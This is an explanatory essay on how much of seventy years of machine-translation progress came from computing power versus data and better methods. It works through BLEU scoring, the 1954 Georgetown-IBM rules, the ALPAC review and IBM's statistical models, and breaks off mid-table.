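# Machine Translation History as a Test of Hardware Versus Algorithmic Progress

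## The question, the three inputs and how translation quality is measured

Machine translation uses computers to turn text in one human language into text in another. Researchers have worked on it since the early 1950s and have completely changed their methods several times. The first programs looked words up in a dictionary and applied grammatical rules that linguists had written. From the 1990s, statistical systems used parallel corpora, which are collections of texts paired with their translations, to estimate the most probable translation. Neural networks replaced the statistical systems around 2015, and since about 2022 people have increasingly used general-purpose language models to translate.

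Over the same seventy years, computers became faster by many orders of magnitude. Translation therefore offers an unusually long record for studying how much of a machine ability's improvement over decades comes from computing power, how much from data, and how much from better ideas.

Forecasters need an answer because many of them start from how much computing power developers will be able to afford. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on very fast AI progress, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 used roughly 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and that better algorithms contributed another factor of about 80. If the algorithmic gain depended partly on the extra compute, because the better methods worked only on bigger machines, a stall in computing would slow progress by more than multiplying the two factors suggests. If algorithms improve independently of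 hardware, progress would continue under flat computing budgets, and a law that covers only models above a fixed amount of training compute would gradually miss more of the capable models. A lot of money is also at stake. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the International AI Safety Report that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data-centre investment on the bet that computing power will continue to matter.

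### The three inputs

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) names compute, data and algorithmic advances as the fundamental factors behind modern machine learning. Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the part used to build a model before anyone uses it. It can rise through hardware progress, meaning machines that do more calculation per second or per dollar, or because somebody buys more machines or runs them for longer. Data is the text a system learns from. Most important are parallel corpora, which pair texts with their translations, but a system can also learn what fluent prose looks like from text in a single language. Algorithmic progress is a fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance,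 thanks to better methods.

These definitions overlap. Translated parliamentary debates are nearly useless to a program that runs on hand-written rules but very valuable to one that learns from examples, so the second program's gains from them are due to both the data and the method. Software that spreads training over a thousand chips doesn't change the model's mathematics, but without it training could use only one chip. Compute can also substitute for data when a program generates its own training examples. Rule-based systems fit the definitions worst, because their dictionaries are a kind of data, but people wrote them and the programs learned nothing.

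*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) offers a practical test for one of these boundaries. The test compares the old method with the new one on a small compute budget, then on a large one. An advance is compute-independent if the new method already does better on the small budget, and compute-dependent if it does better only on the large one. The test does not settle the question of credit, but it shows whether an idea would have helped on the machines of its own day.

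### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the compute-equivalent gain to compare different kinds of improvement. It is the factor by which one would have to multiply the old method's training compute to match the new method's performance. If the old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain score and the new one needs 10¹⁸, the gain is 10²⁰ / 10¹⁸ = 100. A team that runs the new method on 10²⁰ FLOP then has an "effective compute" of 10²² FLOP, provided the gain is still 100 at that scale.

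Often it isn't. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C): the new method with C/f(C) operations matches the old method with C. A little algebra shows how f can grow. Let the old method's error fall with compute as k·C⁻ᵃ and the new method's as m·C⁻ᵇ, with b larger than a. Setting the two errors equal gives

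f(C) = (k/m)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b).

When a/b is 3/4, every 10,000-fold increase in compute multiplies the gain by ten. An idea that gives a factor of 3 on one generation of machines gives a factor of 30 on a later generation with 10,000 times the compute, without any change to the idea itself. Such an idea is a scale-dependent improvement, so no single number describes its value at every level of compute.

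One can also measure how much more capability the new method delivers for the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes the two comparisons. Translation papers mostly report the second kind, as two scores on one test. Converting the difference between the scores into a compute-equivalent gain requires knowing how the old system's score would have risen with more compute, which older papers rarely report.

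### How much computing power there was

Sevilla and colleagues estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. After 2010, it doubled about every six months. In late 2015, large companies began to train models with far more compute than even that trend predicted. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

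| Around | Training compute of a notable system (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 7 × 10⁴ | Interpolated from the 1952–2010 trend of Sevilla and colleagues |
| 1990 | 8 × 10¹⁰ | Same trend |
| 2007 | 6 × 10¹³ | Same trend |
| 2016 | 3 × 10¹⁸ for an ordinary system, 4 × 10²¹ for the largest | Later trends of Sevilla and colleagues |
| 2026 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, as estimated by Epoch AI |

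These figures are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. The line before 2010 is based on only 19 systems, few of which involved translation, and the translation programs of 1954 involved no training. The table records what notable projects used, as a proxy for what the machines of the time could do.

Before 2010, training compute grew at about the pace of chip performance, so better hardware on steady budgets would account for most of the growth. Recent growth has come mostly from larger budgets. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying 1.49 by 3.5 gives 5.2, close to the observed fivefold annual growth. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computation accounts for about a quarter of the recent rise and higher spending for the rest, though the two figures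 cover slightly different periods. Some of that spending pays for longer training runs, to which Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018.

### Scoring a translation

A sentence has many correct translations, so there is no single correct answer to mark a machine's output against. BLEU, which researchers at IBM devised in 2001, instead measures how closely the output overlaps with one or more professional translations. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) sets out the procedure.

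Suppose the human reference is "the committee approved the new budget on Monday" and the machine's output is "the committee approved the budget on Monday". We count how many of the output's single words also occur in the reference, then do the same for its runs of two, three and four words. A word counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference. An output consisting of "the" seven times therefore scores 2 out of 7 for single words, instead of the 7 out of 7 it would score without that cap.

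| Length of run | Matches in the machine's output |
|---|---|
| 1 word | 7 of 7 |
| 2 words | 5 of 6 |
| 3 words | 3 of 5 |
| 4 words | 1 of 4 |

The geometric mean of the four fractions is the fourth root of 1 × 5/6 × 3/5 × 1/4, which is 0.595. The output has seven words and the reference has eight, so the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 8/7) = 0.867. Multiplying the mean by the penalty gives 0.515, or 51.5 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

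The translation "on Monday the panel passed the new budget" is good, and better than the first one, which lost the word "new". But it shares no run of four words with the reference, so its BLEU score is zero. In practice evaluators add up the matches over hundreds of sentences before they take the mean, which reduces the effect of such cases but does not remove the bias against good translations that use other words.

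In 2002, Papineni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU scores and native English speakers' ratings of Chinese-to-English translations. But they compared only three machine systems and two human translators, and a high correlation is easy to get from five points when the human translations are much better than the machine ones, as they were then.

Newer automatic metrics compare meaning as well as wording. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) describes metrics such as COMET and BLEURT as language models tuned on human ratings of translations, and reports that since 2023 researchers have also prompted large language models to evaluate translations. The tuned metrics usually agree with human judgment better than BLEU does, but they are less reliable for languages and subjects outside their training data.

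Human judgment remains the standard for measuring translation quality. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes the two protocols now in general use. In both, annotators mark each error in the text. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), they also give each error a category and a severity, and a formula adds 5 penalty points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for punctuation. A passage with one major error, two minor ones and a misplaced comma thus has 7.1 penalty points. Under Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators mark each error as major or minor and then choose an overall score from 0 to 100.

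Even this standard is not fully reliable. Almaghout and colleagues found that agreement between annotators on MQM scores was well below the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions. Annotators disagreed more about minor errors, which is a problem because the best systems increasingly differ only in their minor errors.

### No test spans the record

No single test set has been scored in the same way from 1954 to now, which makes the history much harder to read. Early evaluations were small, and each used its own method. John Carroll's ratings for the American ALPAC inquiry of 1966 covered 144 sentences of Russian scientific prose, and those of Makoto Nagao's group in 1985 covered 1,682 sentences of scientific Japanese. Papineni and colleagues wrote that comparing successive evaluations was often "a fool's errand" because the judges, texts and criteria all changed.

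Three series cover parts of the gap. The earliest is the set of evaluations that DARPA, the US defence research agency (then named ARPA), ran from 1992 to 1994. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994) report in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* that in January 1994 thirty English speakers judged the output of three research systems and thirteen production systems. They rated adequacy (how much of the information in a professional translation appears in the machine's version) and fluency (whether each sentence reads like good English), and answered multiple-choice questions on the content. The series is valuable because the same judges assessed both rule-based and statistical programs. However, it is short, and the organizers changed or dropped every method they had used in 1992. That year, professionals translated English articles into other languages and the machines translated them back,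 but the organizers then realized that nobody could separate the machine's mistakes from the translator's.

The US standards agency NIST began its *Open Machine Translation Evaluation* series in 2001. The most useful part for historians is a "progress test" that NIST kept hidden and reused. The Chinese-to-English system of Canada's National Research Council scored 24.8 BLEU on that test in 2008, 28.1 in 2009 and 33.7 in 2012, according to NIST's *Official Release of Results* (2012). NIST then released the test, which ended its use as a measure of progress.

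The third series is WMT, now the Conference on Machine Translation, which has organized shared tasks since 2006. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes its main task, in which academic and commercial systems translate the same texts. The 2026 human evaluation contains 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems, according to *In the Blind* (2026). WMT issues new test sets every year, so its scores rank the systems of one year but do not by themselves measure how much systems improved from one year to the next.

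BLEU cannot fill the gaps either, because a point of BLEU is not a constant unit. In the 2012 NIST results, the same Arabic-to-English system from the American company BBN scored 49.5 on the old progress test and 40.9 on a newer set of documents. The best Korean-to-English system that year scored about 11 on the newer documents, but this does not mean that the Arabic system was four times as good.

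What a difference in scores means also depends on how closely related the two systems are. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic scores with human judgments for 6,530 pairs of systems. A lead of 2 BLEU points agreed with the human ranking about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when the two were unrelated. Judging the big changes of method in translation, from rules to statistics to neural networks, means comparing unrelated systems. Small BLEU differences across such a change therefore deserve little weight, and human judgments on shared texts deserve much more.

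### Why only some episodes are informative

Suppose the measurement problem were solved. There would still be what statisticians call an identification problem. A simple model of progress is

ΔQ = α·Δlog C + β·Δlog D + ΔA,

where Q is quality, C compute, D data and A the contribution of ideas. History supplies the rise in quality and, roughly, the growth in compute and data. It does not supply α, β or A. If compute and data both grow steadily while ideas also improve steadily, endless combinations of the three fit the record equally well, and another decade of the same only adds more data points on the same line.

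The usual approach is to estimate how much compute contributed and call the rest algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth that labour and capital don't explain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies the method to the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, but the resulting 95% interval for algorithmic progress, about 2-fold to about 37-fold a year, is too wide to settle much.

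The equation also has a deeper problem that more data would not fix. It adds the contributions of ideas and compute as though each worked without the other, but the benefit of a scale-dependent improvement depends on how much compute is available. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is compute to exploit them, so progress stops soon after compute stops growing. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that much of the apparently steady flow of new ideas is really steady growth in budgets. Causation may also run the other way, if researchers looked for methods suited to large machines because they expected to have them.

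Natural experiments do help. These are episodes in which one input changed while the others stayed nearly constant. Translation has had seven worth examining, though none is clean. From 1954 to 1990, computers sped up enormously while programs continued to rely on dictionaries and rules. Around 1990, IBM tried out a statistical idea from 1949. Between 2005 and 2013, Google used a simpler algorithm with far more text and machines. Researchers tried neural translation in 1997 and again in 2013–2016, using much the same idea on two generations of hardware. The Transformer, a neural-network design from 2017, changed the method when hardware had barely changed. The sixth is the gap between languages with much text and languages with little, where similar methods are applied to very different amounts of data. The seventh is the general language models of 2022–2026, which translate well although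 their developers did not build them chiefly for translation.

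## Dictionary and rule-based translation, 1954 to 1990: faster computers under a fixed method

The trend estimated by Sevilla and colleagues implies that the computation used in a notable computing project rose about a millionfold between 1954 and 1990. Most translation programs of those years still used dictionaries and hand-written rules. The method was not perfectly constant, since the rules became more elaborate and later programs parsed whole sentences. Still, if a lack of computing power had been the main obstacle, faster machines should have improved translation substantially in this period.

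### Six rules on an IBM 701

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. According to Hutchins's reconstruction in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the linguist Paul Garvin supplied six rules and a vocabulary of 250 words, stems and endings. Peter Sheridan of IBM turned them into machine code. The repertoire was just over sixty sentences, most about chemistry, and the vocabulary contained only what those sentences needed.

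Each dictionary entry had one or two English equivalents and up to three numerical codes. The first code called a rule, and the other two were clues for the rules that neighbouring entries called. One of the sentences contains *ugla*, meaning "of an angle", which the program handled as follows:

1. It searched for the longest match in the dictionary and found the stem *ugl-*, which left the ending *-a*.
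2. The entry for *ugl-* offered "coal" and "angle". Its first code, 121, called Rule 2, which told the program to read the second code of the next entry. A 221 there meant the first equivalent, and a 222 meant the second.
3. The entry for *-a* had 222, so the program took "angle".
4. The ending had an equivalent of its own, "of", and its first code, 131, called Rule 3. The program looked for the code 23 in the entry before, did not find it, and so placed "of" in front of the noun.

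The result was "of angle". The different ending of *uglya* produced "coal" instead. As Hutchins points out, these are two separate words in Russian, so the ambiguity arose largely because the dictionary reduced both to the same stem. Another rule changed word order. The Russian for "major general" puts "general" first, and matching codes on the two entries made the program swap them.

The IBM 701 could do 2,000 multiplications a second, and its magnetic drums held about 295,000 bits, or less than 40 kilobytes. Before Sheridan wrote the program, people who knew no Russian had tested the procedure by hand with cards, so the method didn't need a computer for sixty sentences. A computer would add speed and, if someone could build a big enough memory, a dictionary large enough for real texts.

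### The Air Force's bet on memory

The US Air Force paid for that memory through its Rome Air Development Center, where George Shiner worked. In *The USAF Automatic Language Translator, Mark I*, Shiner (1958) argued that earlier demonstrations had no practical application because a full dictionary required so much storage. The new machine, which the Air Force called the AN/GSQ-16, would store every inflected form of every word as a separate entry. Shiner expected rough output at first, but thought that experience with each machine would improve the next until translations were accurate "for almost any purpose".

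The physicist Gilbert King, who led the design, had calculated how much memory this would take and how fast lookups had to be. King (1957), in *The Requirements Of Lexical Storage*, started from the output of the leading nations' presses, about 10⁹ words a year. A working year has about 10⁷ seconds, so to keep pace a machine would have to look up 100 words a second, or one every 10 milliseconds. A language has about 10⁶ words to store, counting inflected forms, and each would need about 10³ bits of grammatical and other information. The memory therefore had to hold 10⁹ bits.

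IBM's *Final Report on Computer Set AN/GSQ-16 (XW-1)* (1959) reached the same figure another way, by estimating that an expert's brain holds 10⁹ bits of professional knowledge. It described the task as "to box a linguist in the machine". The first version, Mark I, had 3 × 10⁷ bits of storage and took 35 milliseconds to find an entry, which made it about 33 times too small and 3.5 times too slow. IBM expected "straightforward development work" to close both gaps.

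The memory was a ten-inch glass disc with 700 circular tracks of microscopic clear and black squares. A spot of light from a cathode-ray tube jumped between tracks, and a detector behind the disc read the squares as they passed. Longer entries came before shorter ones that began the same way, so the machine found "time constant" before it reached "time". If a Russian word was missing from the dictionary, the typewriter printed it in red Roman letters, which showed the compilers what to add.

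King argued that a large dictionary would be enough, for two main reasons. First, a reader can fill many gaps because language is about half redundant. King (1956), in *Stochastic Methods of Mechanical Translation*, cited experiments in which people guessed the successive words of an unknown sentence and had to be told only half of them. Second, the words next to an ambiguous word settle its meaning or structure about 85% of the time, according to King (1960), in *Functions Required of a Translation System*. With enough memory, the machine could simply store common word pairs and triplets with their translations.

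King also ranked fourteen functions of a translation system by priority. A very large, fast memory came first. Word order was eleventh, automatic parsing twelfth, and the analysis of meaning thirteenth, with the note "Problem not yet formulated". Since the memory could grow almost without limit, there was "no concern over adding entries to get out of difficulties". King was betting on hardware, though more on storage than on arithmetic.

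The machine began translating the newspaper *Pravda* at an IBM laboratory in June 1959. *The Photoscopic Language Translator* (Macdonald, 1960) lists the machine's dictionary at about 55,000 stems, or about half a million words with endings included. King's own samples from this period include "Who not know magnetic sound recorder?", which is understandable but ungrammatical.

By 1963, King had partly moved away from the original plan. In *Machine Translation of Chinese*, King and Chang (1963) wrote that they had found no set of grammatical rules small enough to program, so the memory also had to hold exhaustive lists of exceptions, idioms and changes of word order. They called listing even the most common links between words "a formidable job". A bigger disc provided space for such lists, but people still had to compile them.

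The Air Force put the second version, Mark II, into full operation in February 1964 at its Foreign Technology Division in Ohio, with about 170,000 entries. IBM showed a closely related system at the New York World's Fair. Bowers and Fisk (1965), in *The World's Fair Machine Translator*, describe a disc that held 65 million bits, with an average access time of 25 milliseconds. Its capacity was still only a fifteenth of what King had wanted. The program now examined up to four words on either side of each word. To translate the Russian for "with groups" it made eighteen searches, because the preposition means "with" or "from" depending on the case of the noun after it. On average it needed nine matches per word and translated about 20 words a second. A page of its output, translated from a Russian text about the machine, described the translation as "not perfect due to unsolved problems of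 grammar".

### What ALPAC measured

The US government had meanwhile asked the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, for an independent opinion. The committee advised the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) compared the Air Force machine with the alternatives government offices already used.

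| Source of the translation | Cost per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| Air Force's own human translators | $40 |
| Mark II, with human editing | $36 |
| Outside contractors | $33 |
| Joint Publications Research Service, a federal agency that used freelances | $16 |

The first three prices are per 1,000 Russian words and the last is per 1,000 English words. English usually takes more words than Russian, so the gap is somewhat narrower than it looks. But the machine's $36 excluded overhead and equipment costs.

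The machine did not save time either. An average document took 109 days, and a high-priority one took 44. Contractors took 65 days plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words, or 78 days for an article of 10,000 words. Mark II processed about 7,600 words an hour, so it needed less than an hour and a half for the same article. Almost all the delay came from queues, editing and producing the final document.

Costs followed the same pattern. Editing accounted for 31% of the $36, assembling the finished pages for 40%, and preparing the input for 11%. The remaining 18% covered everything else, including running the computer. Even with free computation, the price would have been at least $29.50. A faster computer could not have made the operation competitive with freelance translators unless the output also needed less editing.

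The most informative evidence on quality in ALPAC is a reading test that the American Institutes for Research ran in 1965. Readers worked with the same Russian documents in three versions: a human translation, raw machine output, and edited machine output. The table shows how far readers of the machine versions fell short of readers of the human translation.

| Version | Less accurate by | Slower by | Lower comprehension by |
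|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% | 21% | 29% |
| Physics, edited | 3% | 11% | 13% |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% | 21% | 25% |
| Earth sciences, edited | 5% | 11% | 23% |

King was therefore partly right. Readers understood much of the uncorrected text, and their accuracy suffered less than the awkward English might suggest. But they read more slowly and understood less, and in the earth sciences editing hardly improved comprehension. In the committee's own trial, correcting the machine's output took as long as translating from scratch, although according to the Air Force's figures, its staff edited faster than they translated.

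ALPAC also found no shortage of human translators. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in a typical month. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended that the government support computational linguistics as a science, without expecting practical translation soon, and separately fund ways to make human translation faster and cheaper.

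Computers could also help human translators. In a small trial with four translators at a German military translation agency, translators took on average 66% longer with ordinary reference works than with a computer-printed glossary of the technical terms in their text. They also made a third fewer errors with the glossary. The computer's task was to find entries in a large dictionary, which computers already did well.

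Part of the verdict depended on the market of the day, since the machine had to compete on price with freelance translators, who were cheap and plentiful. The reading test does not depend on that market, but it covers one machine at one date, so it cannot show how much the improvements since 1954 or 1959 had raised quality. ALPAC printed eleven of the Georgetown–IBM sentences beside recent output and remarked that the older ones were more readable. That was because the builders of the 1954 system had chosen the sentences, while the later programs had to translate whatever the Russian author had written.

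### SYSTRAN and METEO

In 1970, the Air Force replaced Mark II with SYSTRAN, a program by Peter Toma, who had earlier worked on machine translation at Georgetown. SYSTRAN ran on an ordinary IBM mainframe. General-purpose computers had made the custom look-up machine unnecessary eleven years after Mark I began work. The European Commission began to use SYSTRAN in 1976, and SYSTRAN's developers kept adding dictionary entries, rules and language pairs through the 1980s.

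Faster machines changed how people used the program. Raw translation became quick and cheap enough that a reader could ask for a rough version of a document just to decide whether it was worth translating properly, as Shiner had hoped in 1958. But in the late 1980s, after two decades of enormous improvement in hardware, translations for publication still needed human editing.

How much the raw output improved over those decades is unknown, because no common set of scores covers Mark I, Mark II and the SYSTRAN of 1990. The European Commission had SYSTRAN's English-to-French output evaluated in 1976 and 1978, and the second evaluation found it considerably more intelligible. But this comparison covers only one language pair over two years, and staff were correcting the dictionaries and rules during that time, so the gain is better evidence for the effect of their work than for that of hardware.

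METEO came much closer to replacing the translator. A research group at the University of Montreal built it to translate public weather forecasts from English into French, and the Canadian government used it every day from 1977. Most of its sentences went out without correction. The program passed sentences it could not analyse to a human translator.

Forecasts suited the method because they use few words and few sentence patterns. A word such as "front" or "high" has several meanings in English but usually only one in a forecast, so the dictionary can list just that meaning and the program doesn't have to choose. Linguists could therefore finish a set of rules that covered nearly everything forecasters were likely to write. The 1954 demonstration had also relied on a small vocabulary and few sentence patterns, but METEO translated real documents that fit those limits.

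The same Montreal group then tried similar methods on aircraft maintenance manuals, which are also technical but have a far larger vocabulary and long strings of nouns whose relations a program has to work out. Evaluators found that machine translation plus human revision cost more than human translation alone, and the project ended in 1981. The group, the decade and the general approach were the same, so the difference in outcome must come largely from the subject matter. METEO itself needed little hardware, and by 1983 a new version ran on a microcomputer.

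Customers could also restrict the language of their source texts. Xerox had its technical writers write manuals in restricted English, with a fixed vocabulary and simple sentences, so that SYSTRAN's translations would need less editing. This improved the translations without requiring a better computer.

### What larger and faster machines added

Larger memories brought some improvement. ALPAC printed four programs' translations of passages from one Russian article on space biology. A program from the company Computer Concepts left about thirty Russian words untranslated, including those for "astronauts" and "peas". A descendant of the Georgetown system left about twenty. The Air Force machine, with its huge disc, left two, one of them apparently because of a typing error.

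But it wrote "cages of different fabrics" where the other programs wrote "cells" and "tissues". Each Russian word has both meanings, and the dictionary listed both, so more entries would not have helped. The machine also translated "serotonin" as "gray-fineness", apparently because it matched two parts of the unfamiliar word to its entries for "gray" and "fineness". Longer dictionaries made some errors of this kind more likely.

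The benefit of each further entry also fell quickly. Bowers and Fisk report that in the World's Fair machine, the 3,500 most common entries supplied 75% of all matches, and the other 98% of entries supplied the rest. Rare words matter out of proportion to their frequency, because a technical article is often about them. Still, once the dictionary covered the common vocabulary, doubling its size could not come close to doubling the quality of translation.

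Faster processors improved translation less than larger memories did. With the same dictionary and rules, a computer a thousand times faster produces the same translation in a thousandth of the time. It can also run a more elaborate analysis, and by the 1960s programs could list every possible parse of a sentence under a given grammar. These lists showed that ordinary sentences have many more parses than linguists had supposed. Programs then had to choose among the parses, and more calculation did not provide a way to do so.

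That knowledge had to come from people, and their labour did not get cheaper as computers did. Suppose a linguist needs half an hour to write and check a dictionary entry. A dictionary of 170,000 entries then takes 85,000 hours, or more than forty working years, whether it runs on a machine of 1964 or of 1990. Rules are harder to add, because a new one can spoil sentences that the old ones translated correctly, so each addition requires more checking than the last. Rule-writing labour was probably the main bottleneck. This explains why faster hardware alone did little to improve translation, because the method had no way to turn extra computing power into extra knowledge of language.

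Another objection is that the test was unfair because the money ran out. The US government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work in the decade before ALPAC reported. Nelson (1967) noted in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had projects afterwards. Still, the translation company Pangeanic points out that some American work continued, notably at Wayne State University, and research also went on in Canada and Europe.

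The funding cuts make the years after 1966 a weaker test of what rules could achieve, but they do much less to support the view that hardware was holding translation back. Computing became so much cheaper that a small project in the 1980s could afford far more of it than the Air Force could in 1964. If computing had been the main constraint, such projects should have overtaken the well-funded ones of the 1960s by a wide margin on general text. More money would have paid mainly for more linguists, and any improvement would have come from the dictionaries and rules they wrote.

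## IBM's statistical translation: an idea of 1949 tested in 1990

Rule-based programs could not use extra computing power to gain knowledge of language. Around 1990, Brown, Cocke and colleagues at IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York, tried a method that could, because the computer extracted the knowledge from existing translations. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), they wrote that Warren Weaver had suggested the idea in 1949 and that researchers soon dropped it on theoretical grounds. They thought the real obstacles were weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text, and computers had since become five orders of magnitude faster. If they were right, inadequate hardware and data delayed statistical translation by forty years.

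### What Weaver suggested

Weaver was a mathematician who directed the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded research. He sent his memorandum to about thirty acquaintances, according to MT News International's *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949* (1999). The memorandum, *Translation* (Weaver, 1949), made four suggestions. A program could settle the meaning of an ambiguous word such as "fast" by examining the N words on either side. It could exploit the logical structure of language, since a 1943 theorem showed that machines can carry out logical deductions. It could treat translation as codebreaking. Or it could translate by way of features common to all languages, which Weaver thought the most promising route.

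IBM took up Weaver's suggestion to treat translation as codebreaking. Weaver had heard of a mathematician who deciphered a message of about 100 words in Turkish without knowing the language, or even which language it was. He guessed that the technique relied on the frequencies of letters and letter combinations, and suggested that a program might treat a Russian article as an English one in an unfamiliar code. He thought perfect translation was "almost surely unattainable" but a process with a known rate of error was possible, so he urged statistical studies of meaning as a first step.

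The memorandum contained no procedure for doing any of this. When Weaver consulted the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1947, Wiener replied that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague. Abraham Kaplan of the RAND Corporation followed up the statistical approach to ambiguous words, but according to MT News International, researchers soon concluded that Weaver had confused deciphering a text with translating it. Weaver's idea was therefore closer to an analogy than to a method, which weakens the claim that only hardware and text were missing for the next forty years.

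### Choosing the most probable sentence

IBM's program translated from French into English. It treated a French sentence T as the garbled form of an English sentence S that the writer originally had in mind, and looked for the S with the highest probability given T. By Bayes' theorem,

Pr(S given T) = Pr(S) × Pr(T given S) / Pr(T).

The French sentence is fixed, so Pr(T) is the same for every candidate. The program therefore only has to find the S that maximises Pr(S) × Pr(T given S).

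Suppose the French sentence is *Jean aime Marie*. The second factor, the translation model, gives high values to English sentences whose words could account for the French ones. It may rate "John love Mary" about as highly as "John loves Mary", since *aime* can translate both verb forms. The first factor, the language model, measures how likely each candidate is as English and strongly favours "John loves Mary". The group did not estimate Pr(S given T) directly because its translation models spread most of their probability over strings that were not well-formed sentences, as Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues explained in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993). A separate language model could correct for that, and building one required only English text.

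The language model estimates the probability of each word from the previous word (a bigram model) or the previous two (a trigram model). To see how much grammar this captures, the group scrambled 38 sentences of up to ten words and had a program choose the most probable order under a trigram model. The program restored 24 sentences exactly and kept the meaning of another eight.

The translation model has three kinds of parameter. Fertility probabilities cover how many French words an English word produces (its fertility), translation probabilities cover which words those are, and distortion probabilities cover where they go in the French sentence. In the pair "John does beat the dog" and *Le chien est battu par Jean*, "John" has a fertility of 1 and produces *Jean*, "does" has a fertility of 0, and "beat" has a fertility of 2 and produces *est battu*. "The" and "dog" produce *Le* and *chien*,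 and *par* comes from an invisible empty word. The program multiplies these fertility and translation probabilities by a distortion probability for each word, which depends on the English word's position and the length of the French sentence.

There are far too many English sentences to score them all, so the program kept a list of partial translations, extended the most promising ones, and stopped when a complete translation scored clearly better than any partial one. This "stack search" came from speech recognition, as did the group's way of estimating language models.

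### Learning word pairs from unaligned sentences

By law, the Canadian parliament publishes its debates, known as Hansard, in both English and French. The group obtained about 100 million words of English with the corresponding French. A program that compared only sentence lengths extracted about three million sentence pairs, of which some 99% were real translations.

The sentence pairs did not show which word translated which. The program could have estimated the translation probabilities by counting linked words, but it needed those probabilities to work out the likely links. Expectation-maximisation, which Dempster, Laird and Rubin published in its general form in 1977, gets round this circularity. It starts from a guess at the probabilities, uses them to share out each word among its possible links, re-estimates the probabilities from those shares, and repeats.

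We can illustrate this with a corpus of two sentence pairs, "the house" with *la maison* and "the flower" with *la fleur*. We use Model 1, the simplest of the IBM models, which ignores word order, and leave out the empty word. At the start, each English word has a probability of 1/3 of producing each of the three French words.

In the first pass, *la* in the first pair is equally likely to come from "the" or "house", so each gets half a count. The same goes for every other French word. Over both pairs, "the" gets 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for *la*, 1/2 for *maison* and 1/2 for *fleur*. Dividing by the total of 2 gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. "House" occurs only once and gets 0.5 each for *la* and *maison*.

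In the second pass, "house" is twice as likely as "the" to produce *maison*, so "house" receives 2/3 of the count for *maison* and "the" receives 1/3. The count for *la* still splits evenly. The probability that "the" produces *la* is now 1 / (1 + 1/3 + 1/3) = 0.6, and the probability that "house" produces *maison* is (2/3) / (2/3 + 1/2) = 0.57.

| After pass | "the" → *la* | "the" → *maison* | "house" → *maison* | "house" → *la* |
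|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Because *la* also appears with "the" in the second sentence pair, "the" increasingly accounts for *la*, which leaves *maison* to "house". "Flower" and *fleur* have the same values as "house" and *maison* by symmetry.

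On the real debates, the procedure estimated that "hear" produces *bravo* with a probability of 0.992. No linguist would have put that translation in a dictionary, but it is correct in parliament, where English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" and French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!"

Calculating the shares by adding up every alignment separately is impractical for longer sentences. If each of 20 French words can come from any of 20 English words or the empty word, there are 21²⁰, or about 3 × 10²⁶, possible alignments. By 1993, Brown and colleagues had noticed that in their two simplest models the sum over all alignments equals a product of 20 short sums, with 420 terms in total. They had not known this in 1990, which they later gave as the reason they had to limit the vocabulary to 9,000 words. The shortcut uses only basic algebra and would also have worked in 1949.

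### The two pilots

In the first experiment, the group trained the translation model on 40,000 sentence pairs, with about 800,000 words in each language. The model allowed any of 9,000 English words to produce any of 9,000 French words, which gave it 81 million parameters. The program learned, for instance, that "not" usually produces two French words and that the most likely are *pas* and *ne*.

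The second experiment was an actual translation test. The group cut the vocabulary to 1,000 English and 1,700 French words and trained on 117,000 sentence pairs that used only those words. The program then translated 73 new French sentences from Hansard.

| Result | Share of the 73 sentences |
|---|---|
| Same as the official translation | 5% |
| Same meaning in other words | 25% |
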